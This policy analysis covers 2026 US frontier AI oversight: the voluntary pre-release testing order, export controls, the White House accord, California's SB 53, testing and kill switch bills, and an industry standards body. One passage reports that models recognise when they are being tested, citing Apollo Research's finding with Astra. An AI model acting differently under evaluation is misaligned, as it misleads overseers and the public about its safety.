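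According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), federal agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive the model next.

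The 30 days come before the release to those partners, according to the wording quoted in IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, though many news reports described them as 30 days before public release. In a staged rollout, a company that gave the government 30 days and then its partners another 13, the length of Google's first stage for Argon, would offer the model to the public after 43 days, not 30. The earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

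*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified threshold with the EU's public criteria. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, as it does in Google's assurance evaluations, but it also prevents anyone outside government from checking whether officials apply the threshold consistently.

The administration finished the framework in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its tests as cybersecurity assessments, so they would not measure flattery, wrong health answers or leaks of private email. An official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according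 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### How voluntary the process is

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. AFP reported that the suspension was brief and that Google later voluntarily gave the government early access to Argon.

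OpenAI was the next company to launch a major model. It had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The 12-day delay happened before the voluntary framework was finished.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues from these events that the process is voluntary in name only. OpenAI may not have felt forced, since it had called for mandatory government testing earlier the same month, but a company that has just watched a rival lose its products has a strong reason to agree to a request. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) similarly describes a proposed licensing law as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current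 approach.

If this view is right, the government can stop a release, but companies do not know what standard they must meet or how to appeal. The order limits the testing period and calls for protecting developers' confidential information and intellectual property, but the government used export controls against Anthropic outside that process. A company whose model passed every hacking test therefore could not be sure that officials would not restrict it.

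### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI company signed an accord on AI safety. Microsoft did not sign. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models' abilities through internal controls, set up a team to do this, work with independent outside auditors and form an independent committee to oversee the team. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

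At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies committed to forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also agreed to announce by then how they would check that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, they are due to have minimum standards for their controls and aim to have the board committees meet.

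An audit of this kind can establish whether a company followed its own controls, but it cannot make up for missing ones. For example, if a company has no rule about altering strangers' photos, an auditor could give it a clean report even if its image tool digitally undresses the people in them. The published commitments also set no pass mark for a model and give the auditors no power to delay a launch.

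### California's disclosure law

California has gone further than the federal government by making disclosure compulsory. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

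The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition excludes a chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly harmful advice. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

California's SB 53 does not give the state the right to test a model before its release or to stop that release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. The aim is to produce evidence for later policy, since a government that acts too early could lock in rules that don't work. The report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without that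 capacity, the state would have little ability to verify what companies claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The requirement to publish by the release date would prohibit a delay like the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro's release and its first model card. It might not have changed much for Muse Spark, because Meta published a summary at launch and the law requires only summaries.

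### Proposals for mandatory testing

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on testing AI models before release, but several bills would create one. The bills differ on who could stop a launch.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the NSA 30 days to review a covered model, which could be extended by another 30. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that a developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. The review would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It would also apply to models substantially modified since their last release.

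Hashim and colleagues compare three broader proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would have independent organisations do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even employees could use them. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

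Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new model would have no earnings from the previous year, so on this description the power might not apply when a company first releases it.

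Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will struggle to regulate AI, because Congress legislates slowly while AI changes quickly. Trump also objects to anything that could hinder the industry.

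### The arguments about mandatory testing

Gottheimer argues that officials need to examine powerful models before deployment, and that private testers cannot take over this role because they lack the capacity and security clearances. The argument is convincing for weapons and cyberattacks, where the government knows things about real threats that companies do not. It is weaker for official tests of health answers or flattery, which need clinicians and realistic conversations more than secret information.

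OpenAI wants compulsory tests, arguing that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. Voluntary testing also lets companies opt out, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do so.

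Delay has been the most influential objection, helping to cut the government's window from 90 days to 30. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the order's voluntary, phased approach. Even 30 days is long for products that are updated often. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, about one every 35, so a 30-day review of each would take up most of the time between releases. Users would also wait longer for improvements. A threshold based on ability would exempt most of these smaller models, but it would leave the most widely used versions without any official test.

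Critics of secrecy worry that officials could misuse it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use the process against companies it is in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was fighting this in court. The Center for American Progress adds that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics, or give one party early access before an election. It does not oppose a power to restrict dangerous models, but it wants Congress to define that power, require disclosure and let companies challenge decisions in court. The test questions could still be kept secret under these rules.

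Weak test methods are harder to fix by law. People in the industry doubt that CAISI has the expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Models that recognise when they are being tested make the problem worse, as Apollo Research found with Astra. An official pass could then give the public more confidence than the evidence supports. But requiring tests would give the government a reason to pay for better methods.

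The cost of testing would burden smaller firms most. The Decoder points out that compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies such as OpenAI, and could keep cheap Chinese open models out of the US market. Lawmakers can limit the burden with thresholds like SB 53's revenue test or the training-cost test in the AI Kill Switch Act. But a small company can build a risky product on a large company's model, so a threshold based on size will miss some products that most need testing.

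### The industry's own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on standards together, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the body is modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms in the US. The companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

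李 (2026) gives the fullest account of the plan in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit auditors. It would also set criteria for which models need evaluation. The founders had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The three companies had first wanted a joint arrangement with the government, but the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

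Each company chooses its own tests, thresholds and comparisons for its safety reports, a problem that a shared standard could solve. If every developer had to publish the rate of successful prompt injections on the same test, for instance, Microsoft's customers could compare the models behind Copilot. Accredited auditors would also be useful to the companies that promised to hire an auditor by the end of the year.

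However, the comparison with finance makes the plan look stronger than it is. The American body for brokers operates under a government regulator, and firms that deal with the public generally have to join. SAFA would start with neither government oversight nor compulsory membership. Its founders would write their own rules, and they would benefit if those rules were easy for them to meet and expensive for competitors. Some in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, who may have little say in the standards.

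Meta, whose apps reach 3.64 billion people a day, and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.
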